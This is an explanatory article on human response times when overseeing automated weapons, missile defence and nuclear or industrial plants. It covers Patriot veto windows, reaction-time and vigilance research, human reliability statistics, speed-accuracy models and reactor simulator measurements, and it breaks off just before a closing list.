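# Human response times for overseeing automated defence and industrial systems

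## Defining the response to be timed

People supervise automated weapons, missile-warning networks, nuclear reactors and process plants, with the power to approve, stop or correct what the machines do. Governments and companies give them this role because they assume a person can notice a fault, judge it and act before it does harm. Whether that assumption holds depends largely on response time, the interval from the first available signal to the completed human action.

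When the computer in the US Army's Patriot air-defence system classes a radar track as hostile and is about to fire on it, a warning appears on the operator's screen. In automatic mode, the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision before the launch goes ahead, according to Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. The track may be an enemy missile, a friendly aircraft, or a false target, which can appear when Patriot batteries work close together. In March and April 2003, during the Iraq War, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Cummings and colleagues connect the friendly-fire incidents of that war with the automatic mode, and they judge 15 seconds too short for an operator to sort out false targets and also check through another channel whether an aircraft is friendly.

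Anyone who relies on a human operator to oversee an automated system needs to know how long people take to complete the correct action after a signal, and how much more often they make mistakes when rushed in a crisis. Some of the evidence comes from research done between about 1945 and 1970 on how crews, analysts and leaders make decisions under threat of nuclear attack. It is unclear how far these findings apply to people who supervise today's systems.

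### The four stages of a response

Specialists in human reliability, who estimate how often operators will fail at a given task, break a response into stages, each with its own start and stop. Xing, Chang and DeJesus (2020) set out the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. They define detection as noticing cues or gathering information, and understanding as fitting the pieces into a mental model until the situation makes sense. Decisionmaking covers weighing options and planning, and action execution is physically carrying out the plan. They add coordination between teams, which matters when several crews share a task. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* uses the more familiar word "diagnosis" for understanding.

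| Stage | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | A Patriot operator in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | a usable sign of the event reaches the crew | someone notices it | sees the new track |
| Diagnosis | someone notices the sign | that person settles on an account of what is happening | works out whether the track is a missile, a friendly aircraft or a false target |
| Decision | the account is in place | the person settles on an action | chooses to reject the launch or let it proceed |
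| Execution | the choice is made | the last control movement or order is complete | enters the rejection |

Only the start and end of a response are easy to time. A recorder can log when an alarm sounded and when an operator moved a switch, but not when the crew understood the situation, unless someone says so aloud or opens the matching procedure. A single figure, the decision time, therefore often covers both working out what is happening (diagnosis) and choosing what to do (decision). Operators also return to earlier stages when a reading does not fit, going from decision back to diagnosis or looking for more information.

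The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 shows why a response time should be measured to the action the situation called for, rather than to the first action taken. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant. Cummings and colleagues recount that the control room had no indication that the valve had stuck and no instrument for the level of coolant in the core, and that hundreds of alarms went off in a very short period. The operators settled on several wrong explanations, ignored some of the information that did not fit, and took actions that made matters worse. Part of the core melted. Timing from the first alarm to the first control movement would have measured how quickly the operators took a wrong action. Xing and colleagues assign separate probabilities to failure through lack of time and failure of thinking, because a crew with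 hours to spare can still misjudge the state of its plant.

### Reaction time and Hick's law

Psychologists have timed human responses since the nineteenth century, and their best-known figures, for reaction time, are very short. Reaction time is the interval from a signal to the start of a simple movement that the person has already chosen or has ready. In the simplest form, the person has one response to make and doesn't know when the signal will come. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 New Zealand adults to press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The mean was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after the researchers subtracted the delays in the monitor and mouse. They estimate that detecting the stimulus took about 131 milliseconds of this and producing the movement took the rest.

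Choice reaction time is longer, because the person has to tell signals apart and match each to its own response. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), 1,466 adults from the same pool of volunteers pressed one button for a blue letter P and another for an orange P or an F of either colour. They averaged 550 milliseconds and pressed the wrong button about 6.5 percent of the time. Checking a colour and a shape and choosing between two buttons more than doubled the time. Times also rose with age, from 472 milliseconds in the youngest group to 590 in the oldest.

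Adding alternatives adds time in a regular way, at least within limits. In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick wired ten lamps to ten keys, one under each finger, and timed how fast a person pressed the key for whichever lamp lit up. (In his first experiment the person was Hick himself, after more than 8,000 practice trials.) The relation that carries his name is

T = a + b log₂(n + 1)

where T is the reaction time, n the number of equally likely signals, and a and b are constants fitted to the task. The added 1 allows for the chance that no signal comes. The logarithm counts bits: each doubling of n + 1 is one more bit and costs another b. Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?*, put the cost in Hick's lamp task at about 200 milliseconds per bit. Hick found time roughly proportional to the logarithm, so a can be zero here. With one lamp, T = 0.2 × log₂ 2 =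 0.2 seconds, close to a simple reaction time. With seven lamps, T = 0.2 × log₂ 8 = 0.6 seconds.

The formula gives implausible results when extended to a control room, with n as the number of things that could be wrong. At 0.2 seconds per bit, the Patriot operator's 15 seconds would require log₂(n + 1) to be 75, or about 4 × 10²² alternatives. Liu and colleagues limit the law to simple tasks with roughly one to four bits of uncertainty, and cite an older finding that reaction time seldom exceeds one second however many signals there are. They think it unclear whether the logarithmic relationship holds in tasks that need much real decision making.

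People respond quickly in reaction-time experiments because they already know every signal that can occur and the right response to each. They also know that the next signal is a second or two away; in the bull's-eye test the interval was never longer than 1.8 seconds. The letter test scored any response later than 1.25 seconds as an omission, which kept slower responses out of the average. A supervisor, however, may wait for hours before anything happens, and then has to work out what kind of event it is.

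Practice makes choosing between responses faster. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which two months of training cut the time added by each bit of information from 73 to 23 milliseconds, and with enough repetition the number of alternatives has almost no effect. But this kind of training requires each signal to have a fixed response. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished skill-based behaviour, which runs without conscious control, from rule-based behaviour, which follows a stored procedure, and knowledge-based behaviour, in which a person has to reason through a situation that no rule covers. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer on air defence, applies his scheme to automated systems. The machine takes over most of the skilled movements and many of the rules, and the operator still does the reasoning. Laboratory reaction times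 therefore best describe the skilled responses that automation has largely taken over.

Simple reaction times set a minimum for any response. An operator who has already decided what to do needs about a quarter of a second before his finger moves. If a system allows him less than a second, he has time for little more than a prepared movement.

### Supervisory control, approval and veto

In supervisory control, a person directs a computer, and the computer runs the process. The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the idea while working on spacecraft, where the radio delay made direct steering from the ground impractical, so some of the control had to be on board. The person sets goals, watches displays and steps in from time to time, while sensors, the computer and actuators handle events from moment to moment. Hawley and colleagues stress that the operator no longer sees the process directly,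 only what the computer shows of it.

Sheridan also drew up a ten-level scale of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the operator. Levels five and six matter most for timing. At level five (approval mode), the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six (veto mode), it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. People often call these "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", but they use the terms loosely. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, find the usual definition of "in the loop" so vague that it is practically meaningless, and note that "on the loop" normally implies only that a person could intervene. They want designers to settle, among other questions, whether the machine waits for a positive instruction or acts unless someone halts it.

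In approval mode, the system does not act until a person consents, so a delay has the same effect as a refusal. If the threat is real, an incoming missile gets through or a reactor keeps losing coolant. The interval to measure runs from the first signal to the completed approval, and it must include the checking needed to make the approval meaningful.

In veto mode, failing to reject an action in time has the same effect as consenting to it. The interval to measure therefore ends when the rejection is complete, and the machine's countdown sets the limit. An average response time is of little use here. If the countdown is 15 seconds and half of a crew's correct rejections take longer, half of the mistaken launches that the crew would have stopped go ahead, however quick the other rejections were. Afterwards, the record doesn't show whether an operator agreed with the computer, was still checking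 or never saw the track, because in each case the operator did nothing.

From level seven upwards, the computer acts first and informs the operator later, if at all, so there is no human response to measure within a single engagement. People exercise their judgement earlier, for example when they decide which types of target the weapon may attack and where it may operate. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) counts both decisions among the practical means of human control. Researchers can still measure how long a supervisor takes to notice that the system is misbehaving and switch it off before it acts again.

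The same system can work in more than one of these ways, and its label may not match how crews use it. Patriot has an approval mode, but Cummings and colleagues report that crews typically left the system in automatic mode. Timing an operator's approvals on such a system would measure a task that the crew seldom performed.

### False alarms, misses and long watches

A false alarm is a warning of an attack or fault that does not exist, and a miss is a failure to recognise one that does. Sensors and the people who read them make both errors. A missed signal has no response time, so an average over completed responses leaves out the worst cases.

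Signal detection theory, which psychologists took up in the 1950s, relates the two errors. It assumes that an observer sees a varying amount of evidence, more on average when a signal is present, and answers yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average evidence with and without a signal, divided by the standard deviation, which is assumed to be the same in both cases. If the evidence follows a bell curve, a watchkeeper who reports 84 percent of real signals, and also reports a signal on 16 percent of the occasions when there is none, has a d′ of 2. If he becomes more cautious and raises his criterion until he reports only 50 percent of real signals, his false reports fall to about 2 percent of the occasions without a signal, and his d′ is still 2.

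People tend to miss more signals the longer they keep watch. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more radar blips as a flight went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He built a simulated display, the Clock Test, in which a pointer moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double step that the observer had to report. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, detections fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments, at least half of the final loss usually came within the first 15 minutes. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's studies,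 but urging the observers to pay attention had no effect.

Observers who do respond also take longer as the watch goes on. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, had 26 men and 26 women watch a mock-up of a highly automated air traffic radar display for two hours, with ten signals in each half hour. The time they took to detect a signal rose significantly. But the National Academies also describe experiments with between 6 and 36 sources to watch, in which performance hardly declined over several hours, though the observers missed signals throughout. A supervisor's display may be more like the ones in those experiments than like Mackworth's clock, so his 10 percent is a poor estimate for supervisors unless it is adjusted.

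Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a Dalhousie University review of about 75 years of research, traces the dispute to 1963, when one pair of experimenters concluded that observers adopt a stricter criterion as the watch goes on and another pair found a loss of sensitivity. The review also raises the possibility that people stop attending to the display for part of the watch. Both a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity should lengthen response times, so a test on fresh operators who expect an alarm will understate the time the same people need late in a quiet shift.

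Automation bias is a different failing, in which a person accepts the machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for himself. Hawley and colleagues describe it as over-reliance that makes operators less attentive to contradictory information. It can also make response times in a study look better than they should. A supervisor who approves every recommendation within two seconds may have long experience or may not be checking at all, and the response time alone can't show which. To find out, an experimenter has to slip in some wrong recommendations and count how many the supervisor approves.

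## Comparing the time available with the time a person needs

To judge whether people can supervise a system, an analyst compares the time available with the time required. The time available runs from the first usable signal to the last moment at which a human action still helps. The time required is how long people take to detect the event, diagnose it, decide and act. The time margin is the time available minus the time required, and if it is negative, the action comes too late. For example, an operator who takes 20 seconds to reject a mistaken launch has a margin of 40 seconds if a minute is available, but acts 5 seconds too late if only 15 seconds are available.

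### Finding the time available

To calculate the time available to an operator, an analyst works out how long the missile will take to hit or the tank to overflow, then subtracts the time the machinery needs to carry out an order and the time that passes before the sensors show anything a person could use.

Suppose a missile is flying just above the sea towards a warship. (The figures in this example are assumptions to show the method, not data on any real ship or missile.) The ship's radar can't pick up the missile until it comes over the horizon, at a distance in kilometres of

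d = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The constant would be 3.57 if radar waves travelled in straight lines, but the atmosphere bends them slightly around the Earth. With the radar at 25 m and the missile at 4 m, d is 4.12 × (5 + 2), or about 29 km. A missile flying at 280 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 103 seconds. At 900 metres per second it takes 32 seconds. If the ship needs 25 seconds to track the missile and fly an interceptor out to it, the operator has 78 seconds in the slower case and 7 in the faster one.

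The faster missile has about three times the speed of the slower one but leaves the operator only an eleventh of the time, because tracking and interception take 25 seconds in both cases. Raising the radar to 100 m, on a helicopter for instance, would extend its horizon to 49 km and give the operator 30 seconds against the faster missile instead of 7. All these figures are best cases, in which the radar finds the missile the instant it clears the horizon and the ship needs only one shot.

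Seven seconds is less than half the time a Patriot operator gets in automatic mode. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (2021), an essay on hypersonic weapons, the defence contractors Cowen and Williams prefer designs in which a person must actively consent, because this keeps the person engaged and reduces automation bias. They make an exception when almost no time is left.

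In a process plant, the danger is often a temperature, pressure or level drifting towards its trip limit, the value at which an automatic system shuts the equipment down. If the drift is steady, the time left is the distance to the limit divided by the rate of drift. Suppose petrol flows into a storage tank at 10 cubic metres a minute, and an alarm sounds when there is room for another 120 cubic metres below the limit. The level will reach the limit in 12 minutes. If the inlet valve takes 2 minutes to close, the operator has 10 minutes to start closing it. (These figures are assumed as well.)

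The same arithmetic works for an emptying tank. After a pipe break at some older reactors, operators had to switch the emergency cooling pumps to recirculated water before the storage tank ran dry. The available time depended on the size of the break, according to the NRC's *Item B-17*, a review of a safety issue the agency identified in 1978. Xing and colleagues suggest repeating such calculations with different flow rates, pump combinations and starting levels to get a range of times.

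Dividing the distance to a limit by the current rate of drift overestimates the time available when the drift is speeding up. A vessel that is 24 degrees below its limit and warming by 2 degrees a minute seems to have 12 minutes left. If the rate of warming doubles every 4 minutes, as it might in a runaway chemical reaction, the vessel reaches its limit in six and a half minutes.

### What 30 seconds costs in missile defence

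Designers of a missile defence can leave more time for a person to decide, but this requires more hardware. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates how much more for interceptors that would hit a North Korean missile during its boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, when its engines are burning. Sensors would detect the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 about 45 seconds after launch, and the defence would need another 20 seconds to work out where to aim. To protect the whole continental United States and Alaska, the interceptor would have to hit the missile by about 260 seconds after launch. That leaves 195 seconds for both the interceptor's flight and any human decision. The solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns out sooner. The defence could aim at it 45 seconds after launch but would have to hit it by 145 seconds, which leaves 100 seconds.

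Every second a person spends deciding shortens the interceptor's reach. For an interceptor with a top speed of 5 km per second, a 30-second decision reduces reach by about 120 km against the Hwasong-15 and 135 km against the Hwasong-18. Ships and drones carrying interceptors would have to stay 100 to 200 km off the coast to be safe from North Korean defences, so they can't make up the difference by moving closer. In the study's model, no safe position allows an interceptor to stop a Hwasong-18 launched from the north-central site towards Boston, even with no decision time. For one launched towards Los Angeles, the area to fire from is very small at best, and a 30-second decision eliminates it.

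Interceptors in orbit avoid the problem of basing but keep moving away from the launch site, so the defence needs a great many of them, and more if their reach is shorter. The study group's estimates exclude the defence of Alaska and the most northerly cities, which would require more interceptors.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed with no decision time | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
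|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 4 Hwasong-15 | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 Hwasong-15 | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18 | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Allowing half a minute for a decision adds 25 to 38 percent to the number of interceptors needed against the slower-burning missile and more than doubles it against the faster-burning one. The physicist Frederick Lamb, who chaired the study, has since argued that the defence would usually need 30 seconds or more to establish that a rocket is an intercontinental missile on an attack course. A system with no decision time would therefore usually have to fire before anyone could be sure of this. In *The "Golden Dome"* (2026), a talk on US plans for interceptors in orbit, Lamb warns that such short decision times raise the risk of firing by mistake.

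### Treating the time required as a distribution

Some crews are faster than others, and no crew takes the same time twice. Xing and colleagues report that most crews complete a given task in a similar time but a few take far longer. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, fitted several standard curves to times from simulated reactor accidents, and the best fit was the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. It has two parameters: the median m, which half of all responses beat, and σ (sigma), which sets the spread. If T is the time available, the probability of a late response is

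P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(T/m) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose operators of the petrol tank take a median of 4 minutes to start closing the valve, with a σ of 0.6, and have 10 minutes available. Then ln(10/4)/0.6 is 1.53, so about 6 percent of responses are late. If stress doubles the median to 8 minutes, ln(10/8)/0.6 is 0.37, so about 36 percent are late.

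Averages don't show how often responses come too late. The mean of a lognormal distribution is m × exp(σ²/2), which comes to 4.8 minutes without stress and 9.6 minutes with it. Both are under 10 minutes, so an analyst who compared only the means would pass the system in either condition, even though more than a third of the stressed responses come too late. The medians are even further below the 10-minute limit. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability from the Convolution*, warn that the single figures analysts usually use can hide the risk from differences between crews and plant conditions.

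The spread matters as much as the median, and researchers have not settled how large it is. Xing and colleagues describe a method for analysts who have only a single estimate of the time required. It sets σ at 0.28, a figure from the laboratory's simulator data. *InSight-R* (2025), a framework for finding likely operator failures in digital control rooms, adopts the figure as an empirically validated constant. But it looks too small for short actions. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024), an overview of the NRC's methods, reports that for control-room actions under about 20 minutes, the 95th percentile can be as much as six times the median. For long actions, Chang considers a ratio of two a reasonable upper bound. The table shows what these ratios would mean for the petrol tank, with 10 minutes available.

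| σ | 95th percentile ÷ median | Late, if the median is 4 minutes | Late, if the median is 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 1.6 | 0.05% | 21% |
| 0.42 | 2 | 1.5% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 2.7 | 6% | 36% |
| 1.09 | 6 | 20% | 42% |

With a median of 4 minutes, the share of late responses ranges from one in 2,000 to one in five, depending only on σ, the spread of response times. Chang's data include crews that started on the wrong procedure and later found the right one, which the NRC's method classifies as errors of thinking rather than slow responses. Including these crews widens the spread, but their delays still matter because an operator who loses six minutes to the wrong procedure closes the valve late.

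An analyst with no recorded times can ask experienced operators how long it would take for half of all crews to finish, and how long for 95 percent. Then σ is the logarithm of the ratio of the second time to the first, divided by 1.645. In an example from Xing and colleagues, half of crews set up a portable generator within 30 minutes and 95 percent within 40, which makes σ about 0.17. They also insist that the time required be measured until the plant reaches a safe condition, not just until someone turns a switch. The petrol example subtracted the 2 minutes for the valve to close from the time available. An analyst could instead add them to the time required, but doing both would count them twice.

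The time available also varies. For example, the pipeline may deliver faster than usual, or the alarm may sound late. Xing and colleagues account for this by averaging the probability of a late response over the possible values of the time available. If the time available is lognormal with a median of 10 minutes and a σ of 0.3, late responses in the unstressed case rise from 6 to 9 percent. Xing and colleagues caution that using a single value underestimates how often responses are late. Chang still recommends a single value until analysts have better guidance, because there is so little information on how much the time available varies.

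### Being late and being wrong

A crew can also act in good time and do the wrong thing, as at Three Mile Island. Xing and colleagues estimate P(wrong) on the assumption that the crew has enough time, then combine it with P(late):

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P(late)) × (1 − P(wrong))

When the NRC evaluated the need for faster automatic controls in 1982, it assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful period just after an accident, and once in 1,000 attempts later. If P(wrong) is 1 percent and P(late) is 6 percent, about 7 percent of responses fail. Doubling the time available from 10 to 20 minutes reduces late responses to 0.4 percent and all failures to 1.4 percent. Adding more time makes little difference because most of the remaining failures are wrong actions, which better displays or training might prevent.

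This method calculates P(late) on the assumption that the crew works at its normal pace. If people hurry and make mistakes as a result, the analyst has to raise P(wrong) by an amount that the formula doesn't give.

### Trading accuracy for speed

Psychologists have a simple model of how errors increase when people hurry. An operator has to decide whether a radar track is a missile or a friendly aircraft. The readings are noisy, and each one favours one answer or the other. He keeps a running total, x, which starts at zero, goes up with evidence for a missile and goes down with evidence for an aircraft. When the total reaches +a he answers "missile", and when it reaches −a he answers "aircraft". If the track really is a missile, the total changes over a short interval dt by

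dx = v dt + s dW

where v is the average rate at which evidence for the right answer builds up, s is the strength of the noise and dW is a random step. The threshold, a, represents the operator's caution. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006), give the results:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²)

The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, climbs from 0 towards 1 as va/s² increases. With v and s both set to 1, and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give:

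| Threshold a | Mean decision time | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 12% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.8% |

Halving the threshold from 1 to 0.5 saves 70 percent of the decision time and more than doubles the errors.

If v, the rate at which evidence comes in, falls by half and the operator keeps his threshold at 1, his mean decision time rises to 0.92 units and he is wrong 27 percent of the time. To bring his error rate back down to 12 percent, he has to double his threshold, which raises his mean decision time to 3.05 units. This is four times as long as he needed for the same accuracy at the original rate, which is a problem for anyone who has a fixed number of seconds to decide whether a faint or ambiguous radar track is a real attack.

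Decision times in the model also vary widely. With a threshold of 1, the formulas derived in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016) give a mean of 0.76 units and a standard deviation of 0.58, with a long tail of slow decisions. Noise alone is enough to produce this spread, even if every operator is equally skilled and cautious.

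With a countdown, the operator has to answer when time runs out, whatever his total is. If he answers according to whether the total is above or below zero at time T, his error rate is Φ(−v√T/s). At T = 1, with v and s still at 1, that is 16 percent, the same as for the watchkeeper with a d′ of 2 in the signal detection example. Sensitivity (d′) grows with the square root of the time, so doubling it takes four times as long. If every decision is cut off at 0.76 units, the error rate is 19 percent, compared with 12 percent for an operator who takes 0.76 units on average but can stop early when the evidence is clear and continue when it isn't.

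The model is based on a statistical test that Abraham Wald and George Barnard developed independently during the Second World War. No other test with the same error rate needs fewer observations on average. The formulas therefore describe the best anyone could do with evidence of a given quality, and a real operator will probably be slower or less accurate.

Researchers have mostly fitted the model to brief choices in the laboratory, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving. Even there the simple version is flawed because, according to the OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, it predicts that right and wrong answers take equally long, which researchers rarely observe. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff improved the fit in 1978 by letting the quality of the evidence vary from trial to trial, which makes errors slower on average, since most of them come from the hard trials. Such experiments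 don't provide values of v and s for a control room. The model is useful for showing how errors grow as people hurry, but an analyst who wants actual error rates has to test people on the task itself.

### Where the models fail

The lognormal formula assumes that every crew eventually responds, but some never do. On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England was filling with petrol. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major industrial hazards in Britain, describes a gauge that let staff follow the level and a separate switch meant to shut the operation down automatically, both of which failed. The gauge had stuck so often that staff timed the filling with alarm clocks, according to a chart of the causes published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). A second JRC account adds that information about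 the plant was presented so poorly that no one recognised there was a problem. The tank overflowed, and by the time a driver smelled petrol and set off the fire alarm, it was too late to prevent the spill, however quickly staff might have closed a valve.

Crews can also miss signals when the instruments work. Chang describes a simulator exercise in which 14 crews had to notice that a cooling-water pump had stopped. One crew did not notice, and the assessors mentioned an alarm that nobody saw and the lack of a questioning attitude. If one crew in 20 would never find the fault in the petrol-tank example, the total failure rate without stress is about 11 percent, and extra time cannot reduce it below 5 percent.

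Adding a second person helps less than multiplying the probabilities would imply. If two people each independently miss a fault one time in ten, both miss it one time in 100. But if they look at the same misleading display, the second might miss half of the faults that the first misses, so both miss a fault one time in 20. Xing and colleagues go further, writing that there are no truly independent opportunities to correct an error. Chang lists five things that can link one failure to the next: the same equipment, the same people, the same place, the same procedure, and closeness in time. Two operators at neighbouring consoles may share most of these. A crew that falls behind on one task also has less time for the next.

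Waiting can also make the evidence worse. Bogacz and colleagues assume that v stays constant during a decision, so a longer look always helps. An attacker can make that assumption false. The American Physical Society study lists decoys and jammers that a missile could release while its upper stages are still burning. Suppose that v and s are both 1, and that useful evidence stops arriving after one unit of time but the noise continues. An operator who answers then is wrong 16 percent of the time. If he waits until four units have passed and weights all the readings equally, he is wrong 31 percent of the time.

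*A martingale analysis of first passage times of time-dependent Wiener diffusion models* (2015) models a decision in two stages, with the quality of the evidence changing between them, and looks for the levels of caution that produce the most correct answers per unit of time. The best level differed between the stages and could jump abruptly as conditions varied. An operator who has learned through practice how long to look before deciding may therefore misjudge this badly in a situation only slightly different from his training.

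## Measuring operators in nuclear plants and industrial control rooms

In 1978 the NRC began considering which safety actions a reactor's designers could leave to operators and which they had to automate. Reactors then in service already depended on operators in some accidents. In its 1982 assessment, the agency assumed that automatic controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times less often than trained operators in the stressful period just after an accident. It also assumed that operator error accounted for 40 percent of a plant's total risk. But it expected the change to cost $72 million across 143 plants, ranked it as medium priority, and acknowledged that a closer analysis could raise or lower the ratio of benefit to cost by a factor of ten to a hundred. To improve the estimate, the agency needed to know how long operators take to act, which hardly anyone had measured.

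### The minutes a design has to allow

Designers had a rule of thumb, the "ten-minute rule", that no safety system should depend on an operator in the first ten minutes after an accident. Bott and Haas, in *Safety Related Operator Action*, a review for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, found no written basis for it, and designers frequently used other figures. A committee of the American Nuclear Society began trying in 1973 to replace the rule with a standard, known in draft as N660. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, voted against the first draft and suggested much longer margins, such as an hour. A trial version in 1976 allowed ten minutes for the most common class of fault, and by 1982 the draft allowed five. Bott and Haas report that the committee knew it had too little data to justify the trial version's values, but wanted designers to have something consistent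 to work from.

To apply N660, a designer first works out how much time the operator has. This must cover an allowance for thinking and an allowance for acting. The thinking allowance gives operators time to get over the initial shock, check that the automatic systems have started, diagnose the fault and plan what to do. In the 1982 draft, the acting allowance included at least 45 seconds for each control movement and a check that it had worked. If the time available is too short for both allowances, the designer must automate the action or change the system.

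N660 became ANSI/ANS-58.8, which first appeared as ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984). A second edition followed in 1994. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions in Non-LOCA Safety*, give its intervals, where n is the number of separate control movements:

| Class of event | Expected frequency at one reactor | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total for one movement |
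|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate frequency | at least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| Infrequent | once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| Limiting fault | once in 100 to 1,000,000 years | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

These are minimum intervals for use in design. The scope of an earlier edition, reproduced by the standards library GlobalSpec, rules out using them to set operators' actual times in procedures or training. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how a plant should calculate, validate and track the time each time-limited action requires. ANS reaffirmed it on 4 October 2024.

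Many safety analyses are stricter than the standard and assume that operators take no useful action for 30 minutes. Lee and colleagues, who work for the Korean plant designer KEPCO E&C, describe this as the practice in Korean licensing for all accidents other than a loss of coolant, however common or rare. They consider it too conservative for the more common events. A longer assumed delay makes the calculated accident worse and brings the result closer to the regulatory limit. Their example is a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries coolant out of the reactor system for treatment. Korean analysts assume that no operator stops the leak in the first 30 minutes. For the American design on which the Korean plants are based, the NRC accepts operator action after 10 minutes. Under the standard, the delay would be 7 minutes if the break counts as a moderate-frequency event, as in Korea,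 or 14 minutes if it counts as infrequent, as in the American design.

Analysts could therefore use anything from 7 to 30 minutes for the same leak, and the American figure is shorter than the standard requires for the class the Americans assigned to that leak. These discrepancies are a good argument that the numbers are arbitrary, but they don't establish that Korean crews can finish in 7 minutes. Lee and colleagues themselves recommend checking whether the standard suits Korean plants before applying it.

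The 30-minute assumption also treats operators as absent, when they will be in the control room from the start, doing things that may help or harm. Changing the number of minutes wouldn't fix this. Bott and Haas point out that N660 likewise sets times for correct actions and doesn't address the consequences of incorrect ones.

### Ten faults in a reactor simulator

The NRC paid for tests in training simulators to find out whether the draft intervals were realistic. In *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982) put 24 teams from three electricity companies through ten faults in a full-scale replica of a boiling-water reactor's control room. The teams were attending their regular refresher training, and nobody told them which fault was coming. Almost all the members held reactor operator licences. A program on the simulator's computer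 recorded every light, meter and switch once a second, and checked the switch positions four times a second to catch quick movements. The researchers also wanted observers to note when each team recognised the fault, but the observers gave up because they couldn't follow four people at once in the first moments.

Response time ran from the first clear sign of the fault, usually an alarm, to the first significant control action that suited that fault. The table gives the geometric mean, an average that a few very slow teams affect only slightly, and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95 percent of teams should respond.

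| Fault | Draft allowance (seconds) | Geometric mean (seconds) | 95th percentile (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater control failure | 300 | 12 | 69 |
| Loss of shutdown cooling | 300 | 7 | 57 |
| Feedwater pump failure | 300 | 10 | 55 |
| Turbine trip | 300 | 17 | 54 |
| Condenser tube leak | 300 | 75 | 322 |
| Radioactivity in cooling water | 300 | 112 | 297 |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | 300 | 185 | 387 |
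| Loss of off-site power | 600 | 12 | 55 |
| Steam relief valve failure | 600 | 89 | 350 |
| Fuel damage | 1,200 | 7 | 22 |

Response times for eight of the ten faults were under the draft allowance, one of them by only three seconds. The exceptions were a condenser leak and a loss of vacuum. For the leak, operators had to check several instruments to work out which of four condensers was leaking, and Beare and colleagues think this may account for most of the extra 22 seconds. The loss of vacuum began with a slow fall in the generator's output, which showed up only as a slight flicker in a digital meter. All but one of the teams acted before any alarm sounded, but response times were measured from the start of the fault, so much of the 387 seconds may have passed before anyone noticed it.

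The draft allowed more time for more severe events, but the measurements don't support this. Teams responded fastest to fuel damage, the most severe of the ten faults, which had an unmistakable alarm and a response that every operator had memorised. They responded slowly to the relief valve failure because someone had to walk round to a back panel and read a temperature recorder. Beare and colleagues conclude that clear indications and practice matter more than how rare or dangerous an event is. They can't say whether fear of a real accident would slow people down, because the operators knew they were in a simulator. They also draw no conclusion about whether the longer allowances are adequate, because only three faults were in the two more severe classes.

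Response times varied widely, with a 95th percentile between 2.1 and 8.1 times the geometric mean, depending on the fault. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, all ten faults had a larger spread than the σ of 0.28 that some analysts now use when they have only a single estimate. Kim and Kim (2023), in *Which Distribution Best Describes Human Performance Time?*, find that the lognormal distribution fits most of the sets of times they reviewed, from reactor simulators and repair work, although another distribution fitted 26 firefighting times better. Several of the nuclear data sets, including one with 12 times and another with 17, are too small to show how often very slow responses occur, which matters most for safety.

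There are several reasons to think that the times in the table are shorter than a plant should expect:

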